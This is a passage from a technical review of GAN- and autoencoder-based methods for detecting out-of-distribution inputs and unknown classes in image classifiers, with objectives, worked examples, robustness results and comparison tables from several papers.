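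If the generator moves its samples onto the data, the classifier's response can undo the move. With ten classes, a beta of 1 and all samples on the data, an ideal classifier's confidence there drops to 0.55, which is just low enough for the samples to leave. With 47 classes, the divergence from uniform is larger, and the samples would stay. Sricharan and Srivastava used 47 classes and a beta of 1 in their experiment on handwritten characters, but their generated images suggest that the samples did not end up on the data in real training.

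### Results on characters and photographs

In that experiment, the in-distribution data were characters from EMNIST, an extension of MNIST that includes letters, and the test outliers were pictures of clothing from FashionMNIST. The classifier was LeNet-5, a small convolutional network. ConfGAN's generator made sharp but incomplete characters, whereas BoundaryGAN's made whole ones. ConfGAN was clearly better than BoundaryGAN at detecting the clothing, and almost as good as a classifier trained with FashionMNIST images as outliers.

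In the second experiment, Sricharan and Srivastava trained a VGG network on CIFAR-10 with a beta of 0.1 and tested it on SVHN, ImageNet and LSUN. ConfGAN did better than BoundaryGAN on all three, with an average AUROC gain of about 12%. The only classifier that did better than ConfGAN was one trained on SVHN, and it did so only when tested on SVHN.

The paper is a short workshop contribution that gives most results as graphs. It reports no repeated runs and doesn't explain why beta was ten times as large in one experiment as in the other. It also doesn't specify whether the 12% gain is relative or in percentage points. BoundaryGAN's AUROCs on similar outliers averaged 71.3% in Lee and colleagues' tests. If the baseline was the same, ConfGAN's average would be around 80% for a relative gain or 83% for a gain in percentage points. Hein and colleagues trained a more accurate ResNet on CIFAR-10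 in the ordinary way, and its AUROCs averaged 86.0% on SVHN, LSUN classrooms and a subset of ImageNet. The test sets aren't identical, but using a better classifier without any outliers may improve detection more than ConfGAN does.

The experiments do not isolate the effect of the opposing KL term either. Changing BoundaryGAN into ConfGAN also reverses the GAN term and swaps the generator's divergence, and no experiment makes these changes one at a time.

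Vernekar and colleagues criticise both methods for relying on low confidence to spread outwards from the edge of the data. This criticism applies less to ConfGAN, because its generator can search anywhere for outliers the classifier is confident about. But the classifier is still a ReLU network, so it will be highly confident somewhere beyond any finite set of samples.

### Searching around noise images instead

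Hein and colleagues also train on the classifier's most confident errors, but find them without a GAN. They avoided generative models because other researchers had found that such models can assign high density to outliers. Their method, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{in}}}\left[-\log P_\theta(y\mid x)\right]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\text{noise}}\left[\max_{\|u-z\|_\infty\le 0.3}\;\max_k\,\log P_\theta(k\mid u)\right]$$

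Here $z$ is a noise image, and $u$ ranges over all images whose pixels differ from those of $z$ by at most 0.3. The inner maximum is the log of the highest confidence on these images, and training pushes it down towards $\log(1/K)$. The weight $\lambda$ is 1.

Hein and colleagues make the noise by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing every pixel at random, then blurring the result and stretching its contrast. From each noise image, they take 40 gradient steps towards higher confidence and train the classifier on the resulting image. Each step changes a pixel by at most 0.0075, so 40 steps are just enough to reach the limit of 0.3.

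The box serves the same purpose as ConfGAN's discriminator. Noise is so far from photographs that the search has almost no chance of reaching one, and there is no generator to collapse or drift. However, every noise image needs a new 40-step search, and the training outliers all lie far from the data.

On CIFAR-10, the search cut average confidence on altered noise from 98.5% to 11.2%, even though the test used 200 steps, and classification error did not rise. Confidence on house numbers fell to 26.3%, slightly below the level reached with plain noise, but confidence on CIFAR-100 images and LSUN classrooms stayed about as high as after ordinary training.

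Results were better with SVHN as the training data. Confidence on classroom images fell from 72.2% with ordinary training to 14.8%. So searching for errors around noise can help with outliers that differ greatly from the training data, but apparently not with near outliers, which were the reason for using a generator. Neither paper tests the other's method.

ACET doesn't remove the high confidence far from the data either. Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until the classifier reached 99.9% confidence. With ACET, the median scaling factor needed rose from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10, but stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100.

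### Outliers that an attacker alters

Someone who wants a detector to accept a particular outlier can run the same kind of search starting from it. The usual test allows changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, which people hardly notice. Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025), in *HALO*, applied this test to a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with outlier exposure. The changes lowered its AUROC on CIFAR-100 images from 90.6% to 0.2%, which means the detector scored nearly every altered outlier as more in-distribution than nearly every real CIFAR-10 image.

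ConfGAN has no guarantee against an attacker who searches for outliers the classifier is confident about, and Sricharan and Srivastava don't test it against one. Its generator also searches for such outliers, but its outputs fill only a thin part of the space of possible images, whereas an attacker can adjust every pixel value separately.

In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) tested OpenGAN, which detects outliers with a discriminator trained against a generator. On CIFAR-10, the pixel-based version's AUROC fell from 81.8% to 0.8% when they altered the outliers. This evidence is indirect because OpenGAN's generator has a different goal from ConfGAN's, but it shows that training against a generator is not enough by itself to make a detector robust.

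Their own detector also has a generator, and it kept an AUROC of 86.2% on altered outliers. However, it also needed real outliers, and training it involved searching for harmful changes to both the data and those outliers. They left the generated samples unaltered because the generator already learns to fool the discriminator, and altering them too made detection worse.

ACET does train against the attacker's search, but originally only around noise. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein retrained it in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020), using a large collection of real photographs as outliers and a smaller limit of 0.01 on the change to each pixel. The table gives AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the data and CIFAR-100 as the outliers. GOOD is their own method, and the table shows the version that enforces its guarantee on 80% of the training outliers.

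| Training | Unaltered outliers | Altered outliers | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.3% | 13.0% | 0% |
| Outlier exposure | 92.4% | 11.0% | 0% |
| ACET | 90.7% | 74.5% | 0% |
| GOOD | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |

ACET resisted the attacks best, but a stronger attack might raise its confidence further. This is a particular concern with outliers because a network's gradient can be exactly zero around them, and a gradient search then fails even if the network assigns high confidence to a nearby image. Bitterwolf and colleagues had to restart their attacks several times and transfer attacks from other models to avoid overrating some of the defences.

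The guaranteed figure instead uses a proven upper limit on the confidence anywhere in the box. The calculation passes a lower and an upper limit for each pixel through the network, layer by layer. If a pixel $x$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, then $2x$ lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The limits always hold but can be loose. Subtracting $x$ from $2x$ using only these ranges gives 0.2 to 0.8, although the true range is 0.4 to 0.6. The limits get looser over many layers, so ACET's 0% means that this calculation could prove nothing about it, not that an attack would always succeed.

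GOOD trains the network to keep the proven limit low. On CIFAR-10, this made it somewhat worse at detecting unaltered outliers. On SVHN, the version that enforces the guarantee on every training outlier had guaranteed AUROCs above 97% on three sets of photographs at a limit of 0.03, and a classification accuracy of 96.3%. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* later obtained guarantees without losing accuracy or detection of unaltered outliers.

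ACET also doesn't defend against the opposite attack, in which someone alters an in-distribution image so that the detector rejects it. In a two-dimensional test by Lyons Keenan and colleagues, training against one kind of attack gave no protection from the other. HALO trains against both. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, its AUROC was 67.5% when the researchers altered the outliers, 66.9% when they altered the in-distribution images, and 48.9% when they altered both. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, no method they tried got above 50% when they altered both.

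Altered outliers remain an open problem. *RODEO* (2025) trains the detector against attacks, using near outliers generated by a text-guided diffusion model instead of a GAN. In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) still find leading detectors highly vulnerable and propose a defence that needs no retraining. It adds random noise to several copies of an input, takes the median of their scores, and raises that median if it is already high and the copies agree closely.

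## Making unknown classes by mixing or altering known ones

BoundaryGAN and ConfGAN use the classifier's confidence to guide their generators. In open-set recognition, the generator can have a more specific target, because the unknown inputs in the tests are usually new classes of the same kind as the known ones. For a classifier of handwritten characters, a useful generated outlier would be a character with familiar strokes that belongs to no known class. Three methods from 2017 to 2021 aim to make such classes out of the known ones. All three train the classifier to assign the generated samples to an extra class instead of making uniform predictions on them.

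### How OpenMax rejects unknown classes

The earliest of the three, G-OpenMax, extends OpenMax, the method from *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*. OpenMax adds an "unknown" output to a classifier after ordinary training. For each class, it averages the logits of the correctly classified training images and measures each image's distance from that average. It then fits a Weibull distribution, a standard model of extreme values, to the largest distances. The fitted curve $F_i(d)$ estimates the probability that an input at distance $d$ from the average of class $i$ is an outlier for that class.

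For a new input, OpenMax ranks the classes by logit and reduces the top $\alpha$ of them. The class at rank $r$ keeps this fraction of its logit:

$$w_r=1-\frac{\alpha-r}{\alpha}\,F_r(d_r)$$

The "unknown" output receives whatever the known classes lose, and a softmax turns the results into probabilities. The published algorithms for OpenMax and G-OpenMax print $e^{-(d/\lambda)^\kappa}$ where this formula has $F$, the Weibull probability, which is one minus that exponential. This must be a slip, because the exponential shrinks with distance, so using it would penalise the most typical inputs.

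OpenMax has no examples of unknown classes to learn from, and it can miss the ones closest to the known classes. Its paper gives the example of an unfamiliar kind of shark, whose logits may be too similar to a known shark's for OpenMax to detect it by distance.

### Mixing class codes

*Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification* (Ge, Demyanov and colleagues, 2017) supplies the missing examples with a conditional GAN. Its generator receives a random vector and a class code, which has a 1 in that class's position and zeros elsewhere. The discriminator also receives the code, so the generator has to produce realistic images of that class. The objective is otherwise the same as an ordinary GAN's.

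After training, Ge and colleagues give the generator codes that belong to no class. They draw all but one of a code's weights from a distribution such as the normal, then set the last so that the weights sum to one, as they do in the code for a real class. With three classes, the code might be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. They mix codes rather than pixels because a conditional generator may keep class separate from an image's other properties, while a blend of two bird photographs doesn't look like a third species.

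The procedure does not keep the weights between 0 and 1. For example, a code of 1.2, −0.7 and 0.5 sums to one, but it is not a mixture in the usual sense and is far from the codes the generator trained on. The procedure also treats the last class differently. With six classes and standard normal draws, the last class's weight has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 2.2, while the other weights have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

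To select training samples, Ge and colleagues have an ordinary classifier, trained only on the known classes, label every generated image. They treat the class with the largest weight as the correct answer and keep the images the classifier gets wrong. They then train a new classifier with an extra class for these images and apply the OpenMax recalibration to its logits. The extra class has its own logit, so its score doesn't have to come from amounts taken from the other logits.

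Suppose an input's two largest logits are 8 for a known class and 5 for the extra class. Ignoring the remaining classes, the known class has a probability of 0.95. If the input is so far from that class's average that $F$ is 0.9, then with $\alpha=2$, the value used for MNIST, the known class's logit is multiplied by 0.55 and falls to 4.4. The extra class's logit, which ranked second, stays at 5, so the extra class is now more likely, with a probability of 0.65.

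### Results on digits and symbols

Ge and colleagues tested G-OpenMax on MNIST, with six known and four unknown digits, and on HASYv2, a collection of handwritten symbols, with 60 known and 35 unknown classes. G-OpenMax had a higher F-measure, which combines precision and recall, than OpenMax on both datasets. With the best threshold, its accuracy on unknown classes was nearly 10 percentage points higher, but finding that threshold requires examples of the unknown classes.

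They also tried the generated images without the recalibration. On MNIST, this simpler classifier did about as well as OpenMax, so the images alone helped about as much as the recalibration alone.

They had expected a larger gain on HASYv2, because 60 classes allow more varied mixtures than six. But the generated images were worse, and some did not resemble any recognisable symbol while others had random dots in the background. The GAN had difficulty converging on all 60 classes at once, so they trained generators on 20 random classes at a time and pooled the output.

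On ImageNet photographs, G-OpenMax did not clearly improve on OpenMax. Some mixtures had unrealistic colours and shapes, and others collapsed into a single class. Ge and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's classes share too few features, so that mixing their codes is not much better than mixing pixels.

### New classes and poor images of old ones

A mislabelled sample may still belong to a known class. Suppose the code gives a weight of 0.55 to "3" and 0.45 to "8", and the generator draws a perfect 8. The classifier correctly labels it an 8, but the expected label is 3, so the selection rule accepts a normal 8 as a training example of the unknown class. The rule also accepts a badly drawn 3 that the classifier mistakes for a 5. It rejects a new symbol that looks more like a 3 than like any other digit, because the classifier gives that symbol the expected label.

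The rule can therefore select images of old classes and discard images of new ones. It does sometimes find new classes. For example, a generator trained on the digits 2 to 7 produced some images that looked like 8s and 9s. A poor image of an old class may also be useful, since it could lie at the edge of the data. But a perfect 8 is harmful when 8 is an old class, because it trains the classifier to reject real 8s.

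Another option is to select images on which the classifier has low confidence. In *Open Set Learning with Counterfactual Images*, Neal, Olson and colleagues (2018) used this method, with a confidence limit of 0.5, in their own version of G-OpenMax, which they built for comparison. The method excludes the perfect 8, but it keeps blurred images of known digits and discards any new symbol that the classifier mislabels with high confidence.

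Those discarded symbols may be the most useful for training. Moon, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Difficulty-Aware Simulator for Open Set Recognition*, argue that samples a classifier already treats as unknown are seldom difficult, so training on them leaves it vulnerable to harder outliers. To produce difficult samples, they train a second network to imitate the classifier's intermediate features on real images. Its imperfect imitations tend to fall inside the regions the classifier assigns to known classes. The table gives AUROCs from their tests on CIFAR-100.

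| Generated samples used in training | 40% of classes unknown | 90% of classes unknown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 77.3% |
| GAN images | 73.7% | 81.1% |
| Difficult features | 76.6% | 80.9% |
| GAN images, difficult features and easy features | 76.9% | 84.0% |

When fewer classes were unknown, the difficult features helped about three times as much as the GAN images. When most were unknown, the two helped about equally, and using both worked clearly better than using either alone.

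Training the classifier to predict uniformly on the difficult features made results much worse, presumably because these features are so close to real data. Moon and colleagues instead gave them a target halfway between the original class label and the uniform distribution, and kept the uniform target for the GAN images.

### Altering a real image

Neal and colleagues start from a real image and look for a small change that makes it no longer belong to any known class. They call the result a counterfactual image because it shows what the original might look like if it were outside the known classes.

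The method needs a way to convert images to codes and back. An encoder $E$ turns an image $x$ into a vector $E(x)$, and a generator $G$ turns vectors into images. The two learn together to reproduce the training images, while a discriminator pushes the reproductions towards realism. A separate classifier learns the K known classes. If $f_i$ is its logit for class $i$, the search for a counterfactual image is

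$$z^*=\arg\min_z\;\|z-E(x)\|_2^2+\log\left(1+\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{f_i(G(z))}\right)$$

The first term keeps the new code close to that of the real image. The second is the negative log-probability of an extra class whose logit is fixed at zero. Its derivative with respect to each known class's logit is that class's probability with the extra class included, so the search pushes down every known logit, and the largest one hardest.

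The second term approaches zero only when every known logit is strongly negative, so equal logits are not enough. If three known classes each had a logit of 5, a uniform-target loss would be zero, but this term would be 6.1.

In a simple example, the code is a single number $z$, and a real image has the code $z=0$. The logits of two known classes are $3-2z$ and $1-z$. At $z=0$, their probabilities are 0.84 and 0.11, and the extra class has probability 0.04. The distance term has zero slope there, so the derivative of the objective is $-2(0.84)-0.11=-1.80$. A gradient step of size 0.1 moves the code to 0.18. The logits fall to 2.64 and 0.82, and the objective falls from 3.17 to 2.88.

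If the search continues, it settles at about $z=0.76$, where the first class still has a probability of 0.66 and the extra class only 0.15. If both logits fell three times as fast, the search would settle at nearly the same point, $z=0.74$, but the extra class would have a probability of 0.66. So whether a counterfactual image leaves its original class depends on how quickly the classifier's scores change as the code moves. The objective has no adjustable weight to correct for this, and Neal and colleagues run the search for a fixed number of steps.

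They generate 6,400 images, label them all as the extra class, and continue training the classifier from its existing weights. The detector's score is the extra class's probability minus the largest known-class probability. The table gives AUROCs averaged over five random choices of known and unknown classes.

| Known classes | Unknown classes | Confidence threshold | OpenMax | G-OpenMax variant | Counterfactual images |
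|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 from MNIST | Other 4 | 97.8% | 98.1% | 98.4% | 98.8% |
| 6 from SVHN | Other 4 | 88.6% | 89.4% | 89.6% | 91.0% |
| 6 from CIFAR-10 | Other 4 | 67.7% | 69.5% | 67.5% | 69.9% |
| 4 non-animal, CIFAR-10 | 10 animal, CIFAR-100 | 81.6% | 81.7% | 82.7% | 83.8% |
| 4 non-animal, CIFAR-10 | 50 animal, CIFAR-100 | 80.5% | 79.6% | 81.9% | 82.7% |
| 20 from TinyImageNet | Other 180 | 57.7% | 57.6% | 58.0% | 58.6% |

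Counterfactual images gave the best result in every row, but never by more than 1.4 points over the next best method. On CIFAR-10, the gain over a plain confidence threshold was 2.2 points, while the standard deviation across class choices was 3.8.

Accuracy on the known CIFAR-10 classes also rose, from 80.1% to 82.1%, so some of the gain in detection may come from a better classifier rather than from knowledge of unknown classes. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found that accuracy on known classes and detection of unknown ones usually improve together. They also found that when both methods were trained better, a plain classifier beat the counterfactual method on CIFAR-10, 90.1% to 87.2%.

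The figures in the G-OpenMax column come from a variant by Neal and colleagues, which interpolates between the codes of two real images and selects by low confidence. *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018) and Moon and colleagues repeat these figures under the name G-OpenMax, so their tables don't measure the method that Ge and colleagues proposed.

### Teacher, explorer and student

Jang and Kim (2021), in *Teacher-Explorer-Student Learning*, return to a generator that learns alongside the classifier. The student is the classifier that will eventually detect outliers. It has a separate yes-or-no output for each known class and one for "unknown". The explorer is a GAN whose generator minimises

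$$\mathbb{E}_z\left[\log(1-D(G(z)))+\lambda\,\mathrm{BCE}\big(y_U,\,S(G(z))\big)\right]$$

Here $S$ is the student, $y_U$ is the label "unknown", and BCE is the binary cross-entropy between the label and the student's outputs. The generator is trained to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real and the student labels as unknown. This is BoundaryGAN's objective with an extra class in place of the uniform target, so it again rewards the generator for samples that the classifier already handles correctly.

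A filter strengthens this tendency by letting the student train on a generated image only if its score for every known class is below 0.3. Jang and Kim added the filter because the generator sometimes makes images that look like known classes, and labelling those as unknown could reduce accuracy. But the filter also removes outliers that the student confidently mislabels. In a test on four clusters of points, the generator's samples all got high known-class scores at first, and none passed the filter until after 19 rounds of training.

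The teacher is an ordinary classifier, already trained on the known classes, that supplies softer labels for the real images. Let $s$ be the teacher's probability for the correct class, after temperature scaling has spread the probabilities out, and let $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ be its extremes over the images the teacher classifies correctly. The student's target for the correct class is

$$q=0.7+0.3\,\frac{s-s_{\min}}{s_{\max}-s_{\min}}$$

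and the remaining $1-q$ goes to "unknown". If $s$ ranges from 0.4 to 0.9, an image with an $s$ of 0.8 gets a target of 0.94 for its class and 0.06 for "unknown". An image that the teacher misclassifies gets 0.7 and 0.3.

Unlike the uniform target, these labels apply to real images, vary with how typical each image is, and assign the uncertainty to a single "unknown" output. Every generated image that passes the filter instead gets the full "unknown" label.

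The soft labels were essential. With MNIST digits as known classes and letters as unknown ones, adding the teacher alone improved the F-measure, but adding the explorer alone did not. With CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the explorer alone made results slightly worse. Using both gave the best results in both tests. The explorer probably did not help on its own because the "unknown" output then learns only from the generator's own samples, so it gives the generator little guidance about where to generate samples.

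Jang and Kim's AUROCs are much higher than the counterfactual method's, but most of the difference comes from the student's network and scoring rule.

| Test | Counterfactual images | Student's network alone | Teacher-Explorer-Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.8% | 98.9% | 99.3% |
| SVHN | 91.0% | 94.1% | 95.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 69.9% | 90.3% | 90.5% |
| CIFAR-10 against 10 CIFAR-100 classes | 83.8% | 90.7% | 95.1% |
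| CIFAR-10 against 50 CIFAR-100 classes | 82.7% | 90.2% | 92.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 58.6% | 73.0% | 73.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the teacher and explorer added only 0.2 points to a network that was already 20 points ahead. They helped most clearly when the known classes were vehicles and the unknown classes were ten kinds of animal, adding 4.4 points.

### When unknown classes do not resemble known ones

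All three methods assume that unknown classes share the features of known ones. Ge and colleagues state this assumption and leave objects from other datasets out of their tests. Neal and colleagues assume that one set of codes can describe both known and unknown classes. Jang and Kim's method makes the assumption by using a discriminator that keeps the generated images similar to the training data.

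The assumption is reasonable for characters, since different alphabets share many strokes, but less plausible for photographs. A generator trained only on vehicles has not learned to generate fur, so mixing or altering its codes is unlikely to produce a cat. Neal and colleagues suspect that combining the features of large, flexible objects such as animals rarely produces a realistic new class.

However, detection doesn't always suffer when the assumption fails. Counterfactual images improved on the confidence threshold by 2.2 points when the known classes were vehicles and the unknown ones were animals, the same gain as when both came from CIFAR-10's usual mixture. If the benefit came mainly from resemblance, the gain should have been smaller with the animals. Perhaps the generated images help mainly by tightening the regions that the classifier assigns to known classes.

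Jang and Kim's results on outside datasets are also mixed. With MNIST as the known data, the teacher and explorer raised the F-measure from 0.953 to 0.972 on pure noise, which looks nothing like digits. The average F-measure rose only from 0.836 to 0.839 when CIFAR-10 was the known data and the unknowns were photographs from ImageNet and LSUN.

More recent papers still describe image quality as the main obstacle. *Exploring Dualistic Meta-Learning to Enhance Domain Generalization in Open Set Scenarios* (2026) describes the images from such generators as far from realistic and less effective on complex datasets, and *BackMix* (2025) adds that generative modules require more computation and make performance unstable. Diffusion models address the quality problem. *BOOD* (2025) still alters a known example until its original class becomes less probable, but uses a diffusion model to produce the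 image.

GANs are still used for more specialized kinds of data. *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (2025) presents a successor to G-OpenMax. The method trains a GAN and identifies drones by their radio signals, assigning unfamiliar signals to an extra class.

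## Covering the whole edge of the data

A classifier with an extra class needs training outliers on every side of the data, and one trained to give uniform predictions on outliers needs them wherever it would otherwise be confident. BoundaryGAN's objective doesn't require this coverage, because it scores each generated sample separately, by how real the sample looks and how uncertain the classifier is about it, and averages the scores. A generator can therefore get a high average by putting all its samples on one high-scoring stretch of the edge.

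### Why one stretch is enough

In an ordinary GAN, training against the discriminator pushes the generator to spread out its samples. Suppose the data fill two cells equally and the generator puts all its samples in the left one. Generated samples are then twice as dense as data in the left cell, so the ideal discriminator outputs 1/3 there and 1 in the right cell. The generator can lower its loss by moving some samples to the right cell, where the discriminator would rate them as far more likely to be real.

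This incentive disappears away from the data, where the ideal discriminator outputs zero however many generated samples there are. If the classifier is equally uncertain on both sides of the data, a generator that produces samples only on the left side has the same loss as one that produces them on both.

Joint training can make the imbalance worse. Once samples gather on the left, the classifier learns to make uniform predictions there and the KL term falls to zero. On the right, where it has received no outliers, a ten-class classifier may still have a confidence of 0.91, which gives a KL divergence of 1.85. With a beta of 1, moving a sample from left to right would raise its loss by 1.85, so training steers the generator away from the places where the classifier most needs outliers. ConfGAN's reversed KL term would draw samples to the right, but it would do nothing to keep any on the left.

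### The coverage experiments

Lee and colleagues generated samples all around the edge of two clusters in the plane, but they had already trained the classifier on outliers from a square around the clusters, from −10 to 10 on each axis. The classifier was therefore uncertain on every side of the clusters before the generator started, which removes the imbalance described above. Vernekar and colleagues object that this test is unrealistic, because the generator is supposed to supply outliers that nobody has yet.

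They trained the classifier and the GAN together from scratch on their own two clusters. After much tuning, the GAN's samples lay close to the data but left much of the edge empty. The samples also varied too little to improve detection. Vernekar and colleagues later got the same result in three dimensions, with two classes on opposite parts of a sphere's surface. They expect coverage to be even worse in higher dimensions.

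Both results come from plots, without a measurement of how much of the edge the samples covered, and some other setting might work. Still, two and three dimensions should be the easiest cases, so the failure is a serious problem for the claim that BoundaryGAN follows the edge. The method can still be useful, because joint training improved detection in Lee and colleagues' image experiments. Partial coverage may be enough for some gain.

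### Penalising similar samples

One repair is to add a term that compares the generated samples with each other. Lee and colleagues reasoned that outliers occupy a much larger space than the data, so the generator's distribution should have high entropy. A GAN produces samples without giving their density, which makes the entropy hard to compute. They therefore tried the pull-away term from earlier work on GANs:

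$$PT=\frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos^2\theta_{ij}$$

Here $M$ is the number of samples in a batch, and $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between samples $i$ and $j$, treated as vectors from the origin. The term is the average squared cosine over all pairs, so it is 1 if all samples lie on one line through the origin and 0 if they are all perpendicular to each other. The generator minimises this term along with its usual loss.

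The pull-away term is only a rough measure of coverage because it compares samples by their angles from the origin. Four samples in a plane at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135° give a term of 1/3, the same as two copies at 0° and two at 90°. Samples on opposite sides of the origin have a cosine of −1, which squares to 1, so they add as much to the term as identical samples do. Duplicates are less of a concern with images. A batch of 64 samples with 3,072 values each can in principle be all perpendicular, and any repeated image then raises the term above its minimum.

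The table gives Lee and colleagues' results with and without the term.

| Data | Test outliers | Rejected, without | Rejected, with | AUROC, without | AUROC, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 90.1% | 92.3% | 97.6% | 98.1% |
| SVHN | TinyImageNet | 99.0% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| SVHN | LSUN | 98.9% | 100.0% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 25.4% | 13.2% | 66.8% | 69.5% |
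| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 35.0% | 44.8% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 39.1% | 49.1% | 75.1% | 80.7% |

For the CIFAR-10 classifier, the AUROC rose, but the share of house numbers rejected fell by almost half, to slightly below the 13.7% rejected with ordinary training. This could happen if more house numbers received lower confidence than typical CIFAR-10 images, but fewer received confidence low enough for the detector to reject them.

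Lee and colleagues call the gains relatively marginal and leave the term optional because it makes training more complex. That description seems too modest for the two sets of photographs, where the CIFAR-10 classifier's AUROC rose by about six points. However, they report no repeated runs, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

### Starting from the training images

Vernekar and colleagues replace the GAN with a method that makes outliers from each training image, so every part of the data has some. They assume that the images of each class lie near a thin, curved surface in the space of all possible pixel values. A conditional variational autoencoder learns these surfaces. Its encoder compresses an image into a short code, and its decoder turns the code and a class label back into an image. Small changes to the code move the decoded image along the surface.

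An outlier can lie off this surface or on a part of it that the data don't reach. To make one off the surface, Vernekar and colleagues take a training image $x$ with code $z$ and compute the Jacobian $J$ of the decoder, the matrix of derivatives of every pixel with respect to every number in the code. Its columns point along the surface, so any vector $v$ with $J^\top v=0$ is perpendicular to it. The outlier is

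$$\tilde{x}=x+s\,v$$

where $v$ is a random perpendicular vector of length 1 and $s$ is a random step length between 0.1 and 1.

To make an outlier on the surface, they fit a Gaussian to the codes of each class, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. They find the radius $r$ that contains 95% of the training codes, draw new codes from the shell

$$(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)=r^2$$

and decode them.

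For example, suppose the decoder turns a single number $z$ into the point $(z, z^2)$, so the surface is a parabola. At $z=1$ the Jacobian is $(1,2)$, and a perpendicular vector of length 1 is about $(-0.89, 0.45)$. A step of 0.5 along this vector moves the point $(1,1)$ to about $(0.55,1.22)$, off the parabola. If the codes have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the shell consists of the codes −1.96 and 1.96. They decode to $(-1.96,3.84)$ and $(1.96,3.84)$, on the parabola but beyond most of the data.

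On real images, the steps off the surface mostly changed the background, while the codes from the shell changed the object. Vernekar and colleagues trained a classifier with an extra class on both kinds of outlier. The table compares this classifier's FPR95 with the FPR95 of ordinary training and BoundaryGAN.

| Data | Test outliers | Ordinary training | BoundaryGAN | Autoencoder outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
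| MNIST | EMNIST letters | 28.0% | 31.0% | 1.6% |
| MNIST digits 0–4 | MNIST digits 5–9 | 18.2% | 21.9% | 23.0% |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 84.5% | 87.4% | 4.1% |
| FashionMNIST, five classes | Other five classes | 73.5% | 55.8% | 19.7% |

The classifier rejected nearly all the letters, but it did worse on unseen digits than an ordinarily trained classifier. A step of length 1, spread over the 784 pixels of a digit, changes a typical pixel by only about 0.04, so the outliers off the surface are digits with faint noise. The classifier may therefore have learned to detect small differences in pixel values, which would help with images from another dataset but not with digits from MNIST. This can't be the whole explanation, though, since detection of unseen clothing classes improved greatly.

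The choice of settings may also have helped. Vernekar and colleagues tuned the MNIST classifier partly on its AUROC against NotMNIST, a set of typeface letters fairly similar to the handwritten letters in the test. They didn't test the method on colour photographs.

### How dimension affects coverage

In these experiments, each digit image has 784 pixels and its code has 8 numbers, so 776 independent directions are perpendicular to the surface at each image. Vernekar and colleagues point out that covering them all would require many outliers per training image. Taking one step each way along every perpendicular axis would produce 1,552 outliers per image, or about 93 million for the 60,000 training digits. Even these would leave wide gaps, because the direction midway between all the positive axes is about 88° from the nearest axis.

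The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the dimension. Suppose every direction from a point must have a sample within 60° of it. Three samples are enough in a plane, and six are enough in three dimensions. In $d$ dimensions, one sample covers at most a fraction $e^{-d/8}$ of all directions, so at least $e^{d/8}$ samples are needed. For 776 dimensions, that is more than $10^{42}$.

If a GAN's random input has 100 numbers, its outputs form a set of at most 100 dimensions, while the edge of a solid region in a 784-dimensional space has 783. Such a generator cannot cover the whole edge, so the classifier has to generalise from the samples it gets. Vernekar and colleagues still found that a few outliers per image were enough to improve detection.

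### Surrounding each class separately

A GAN has much less edge to cover if it generates an autoencoder's codes instead of images. *UQGAN* (Oberdiek, Fink and Rottmann, 2022) trains a GAN on codes of 32 numbers for MNIST and 128 for colour photographs. By the formula above, having a sample within 60° of every direction takes at least 55 samples in 32 dimensions and at least about nine million in 128. The autoencoder finishes training before the GAN starts, and its decoder turns the generated codes into images for the classifier.

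The generator also produces outliers around each class separately. It receives a class label with its random vector, and the classifier has a yes-or-no output for every class. When an image is generated for "cat", the classifier learns to output "no" for "cat". The image may look like a deer, which is acceptable because a deer is outside the cat class. The labels guarantee that every class gets some outliers, but the outliers for a class could all be on one side of that class.

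For class $y$, the generator minimises the average of

$$-D(\tilde{z}\mid y)-\lambda_{\text{cl}}\log C(\text{out}\mid\tilde{x},y)+\lambda_R L_R$$

Here $\tilde{z}$ is the generated code, $\tilde{x}$ is the decoded image, and $C(\text{out}\mid\tilde{x},y)$ is the classifier's probability that the image lies outside the class. $D$ is the critic of a Wasserstein GAN, and its scores reflect how far the codes are from the data. It can therefore pull samples towards the data even when the two don't overlap, which BoundaryGAN's ideal discriminator can't do.

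The last term spreads the samples around the class. For a real code $z$, let $\alpha_{ij}$ be the angle between the directions from $z$ to two generated codes. The penalty is the average over all pairs of

$$-\log\frac{\alpha_{ij}}{\pi}$$

This term is zero for codes on opposite sides of $z$, 0.69 for codes at right angles and 4.6 for codes 1.8° apart. It suits the purpose better than the pull-away term because it measures angles from the data instead of the origin and treats codes on opposite sides as far apart. In two-dimensional tests, the samples surrounded two overlapping Gaussian classes without earlier training on outliers.

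Oberdiek and colleagues then trained classifiers on half the classes of each image dataset and tested them on the other half together with several outside datasets. The table gives AUROCs. GEN is an earlier method that also trains a GAN on an autoencoder's codes but doesn't surround each class separately.

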